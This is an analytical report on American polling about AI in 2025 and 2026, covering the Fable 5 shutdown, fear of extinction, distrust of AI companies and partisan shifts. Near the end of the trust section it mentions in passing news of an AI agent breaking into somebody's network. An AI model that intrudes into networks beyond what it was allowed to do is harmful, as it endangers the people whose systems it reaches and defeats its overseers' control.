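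The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the yearly figures. The share who were more concerned than excited was 38 percent in 2022, jumped to 52 percent in 2023 as ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the share went from 52 to 51 percent.

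Although the average held steady, concern rose from 47 to 55 percent among adults under 30 between 2025 and 2026 and fell from 52 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. Jobs are a more likely reason for the rise among young adults than the Fable 5 shutdown. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs had grown from 61 to 73 percent in two years. Pew did the 2026 interviews in late June, so someone who saw only the figure for young adults might mistake the rise for a reaction to the shutdown.

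### Interviews during the shutdown

Pew surveyed 3,488 people from June 22 to 28, 2026, when Fable 5 had been off for more than a week. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50 percent of the 5,023 people surveyed the previous June (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Chance alone could produce a 2-point difference between samples of that size. The question could also miss a change in fear of AI risks, since people can become more afraid of cyberattacks without feeling any different about AI in their daily lives.

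The best before-and-after evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 from June 16 to July 19; 1,241 people took part both times. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 percent. Among people who answered both times, the average change was a fall of 1.4 points, with an uncertainty range from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise, so a large increase in pessimism is very unlikely.

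The survey could detect a change in opinion, since the share of Americans opposed to new data centers in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same months. It showed no similar shift toward a negative view of AI's overall effect on the country.

People did not report hearing more about AI, either. In the spring, 78 percent said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it, compared with 76 percent in the summer. The shutdown was a major story for people who follow AI closely, but many others may hardly have noticed it.

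For its summer survey, Annenberg interviewed 652 people by June 28, while Fable 5 was off, and 668 from July 7, after it had returned. Comparing the two groups would come closer to isolating the shutdown's effect, but the published tables combine them, and each group has a margin of error of about 5 points.

Views on the pace of AI also look stable, although the two available polls are not perfectly comparable. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64 percent told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

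| Interviews | Pollster | View | Share | Adults interviewed (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–7, 2025 | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 1,562 (±2.5) |
| June 9–15, 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 50% | 5,023 |
| February 17–23, 2026 | Pew | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 5,119 |
| February 17–March 20, 2026 | Annenberg | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% | 1,330 |
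| March 19–23, 2026 | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% | 1,397 (±3.3) |
| **June 12–July 1, 2026** | | **Fable 5 is switched off** | | |
| June 16–July 19, 2026 | Annenberg | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 39% | 1,320 (±3.5) |
| June 22–28, 2026 | Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% | 3,488 |
| September 24–28, 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 2,140 (±2.9) |
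| Released September 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | – |

None of these questions mentions the Fable 5 order. The answers also show almost nothing about how people reacted to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because that news broke on September 28, the last day of AP-NORC's interviews and two days before Quinnipiac published its results.

### Fear of extinction depends on the question

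In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of Americans were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A poll two weeks earlier, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), had a similar result, with about two-thirds seeing at least a moderate risk.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed the warnings AI industry leaders had given the public that month. They may well have, but a poll taken after a warning can show only that people are worried. To show that the warning worried them, someone would have had to ask the same question beforehand.

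Older polls on extinction can't supply the missing figure because they asked different questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The interviews ended on June 3, nine days before the shutdown. Earlier in the year, 41 percent told YouGov they were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. These results don't show that fear almost tripled by September, because a person who puts the risk at 5 percent can be "somewhat concerned" about it and still not call it likely.

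Polls on whether people like AI are also hard to compare. In an NBC News poll from early March, 26 percent of voters viewed AI favorably and 46 percent negatively, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a July poll by HarrisX, the favorable share was 56 percent, according to *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026). The gap is far more likely to reflect a difference in method than a doubling of AI's popularity over a spring and summer of warnings and shutdowns. In the NBC poll, 28 percent of voters gave neither a favorable nor a negative answer, compared with 8 percent in the HarrisX poll.

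Many people who say extinction is likely do not seem to dwell on it. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues, and even among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. Some may never have thought about the question before being polled, while others may sincerely believe extinction is likely but see nothing they can do about it. Either way, a shutdown could change what people tell pollsters about extinction without much affecting how they vote.

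Misuse worries more people than loss of control does. Asked to choose, 52 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want AI development slowed but not stopped.

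### Believing the danger, distrusting the companies

Americans have little trust in the people who give the warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none.

In Pew's surveys, 59 percent of respondents already lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly in 2024, and the same share did in February 2026. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent over the past year. Pew also found that the share lacking confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in February 2026. The Fable 5 order can't have caused that increase, because it came four months after Pew's interviews.

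CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), a May survey of 2,064 adults, offers the closest evidence on whether the public thinks AI companies' warnings are sincere. Large majorities thought companies encourage people to use AI because they want to gain power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought companies also want to advance science or make tasks easier. But the question was about why companies promote AI, and people who suspect those motives might either believe or doubt the companies' warnings.

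The public does not seem to have dismissed the warnings of September 2026 as another false alarm, even though GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless and Fable 5 had been back on sale since July without an obvious disaster. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given several options, 30 percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

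The poll results fit poorly with the idea that the public has stopped listening. But they can't rule out a cry-wolf effect, because concern might have been even higher without the earlier alarms. Much of the public's worry may also come from sources other than company warnings, such as concern about jobs or news of an AI agent breaking into somebody's network.

### The parties change places

Republicans used to be the more worried party. In 2023, 59 percent of them told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 46 percent of Democrats. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent. The gap had closed because Republicans relaxed while Democrats grew more anxious. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

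Other polls suggest that Democrats have since become more concerned about AI than Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The gap was narrower when those who were somewhat concerned were included, at 89 and 78 percent. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The two pollsters asked different questions, so it is hard to tell whether the gap grew between March and September.

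The change in trust is easier to measure because Pew repeated its questions. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| No confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

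The figures for government probably reflect Donald Trump replacing Joe Biden more than anything that happened in AI. The split over companies is more surprising, because there was almost none in 2024. Axios (2026) reports the same pattern in a yearly survey of corporate reputations, where OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Companies with smaller party gaps generally had better reputations. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 most visible brands in the survey published in May, so its feud with the Pentagon had evidently not ruined its public reputation.

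Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to want the United States to lead the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said this was extremely or very important. People who hold this view have an extra reason to resent a shutdown, even if they accept that the model was dangerous.

The parties have moved apart since 2024, but there is little sign that the Fable 5 shutdown pushed them further apart. In Annenberg's surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact fell from 45 to 41 percent among Democrats and from 38 to 36 percent among Republicans. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. Both parties also turned against data centers. In the two-actor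 model, wary and trusting observers drift apart after a silent shutdown, but Democrats and Republicans did not visibly do so. Each survey included only about 500 Republicans, though, so Annenberg could easily have missed a shift of a few points.

### What the president tells Republicans

Political scientists call signals from party leaders about what to think "elite cues." Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested their strength by telling some Americans that Trump supported a particular policy. Republicans became more favorable to the policy whether it was liberal or conservative. The experiment covered familiar issues such as the minimum wage. People have had less time to settle their views on AI, so a president might influence them more on that subject, though this is a guess.

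Trump has sent inconsistent signals on AI. In June 2026 his administration called Anthropic's models a national security threat. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19 he said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed any robust regulation.

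*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, began the day after the "hoax" remark. Asked for their top priority in AI, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation, compared with 80 and 10 percent of Democrats. Within two days of the remark, most Republicans still put safety first. Only 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president.

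The poll deserves some caution. It has a margin of error of 4 points, and its one-page release omits the names of the pollster and the funder. "Safety" can also mean protecting children or personal data, so a voter could choose it and still agree that talk of extinction is a hoax. And 42 percent of Republicans were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy, so a clearer message might win many of them over.

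AP-NORC's interviews ended two weeks after the remark. Most Republicans still thought it important to keep AI under human control, and 67 percent of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. As long as that remains true, party leaders may have less influence over opinion on AI than on older issues.

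These polls all predate Trump's softer statements of October and November, so they can't show whether Republicans followed him. If his cues matter, Republican concern should have dipped after September 14 and recovered by the end of November. Testing this would require monthly polls with the same question.

### Why a trend cannot isolate one episode

Annenberg's two surveys span the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release, shutdown and return of Fable 5. A rise in fear over those months could have come from any of these events, from data centers, or from something else. A lack of overall change would not rule out an effect either, because the order may have frightened some people while the model's uneventful return reassured others.

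National polls can also miss an effect because most people never hear the news. Suppose that one adult in five heard about the Fable 5 order, and that it raised the share of that group who thought AI was dangerous by 10 points. That would be a large effect compared with those in the experiments on precautions and redactions, but it would raise the national figure by only 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, two separate polls would need about 9,800 people each, and most polls on AI have between 1,000 and 5,000.

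Daily surveys, like those already running when American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, would at least narrow down when opinion changed. Asking people whether they had heard of the shutdown would also help, although those who had would tend to be people who already followed AI. Even a jump on June 13 would not reveal the effect of the silence, because Anthropic had already published its explanation by then.
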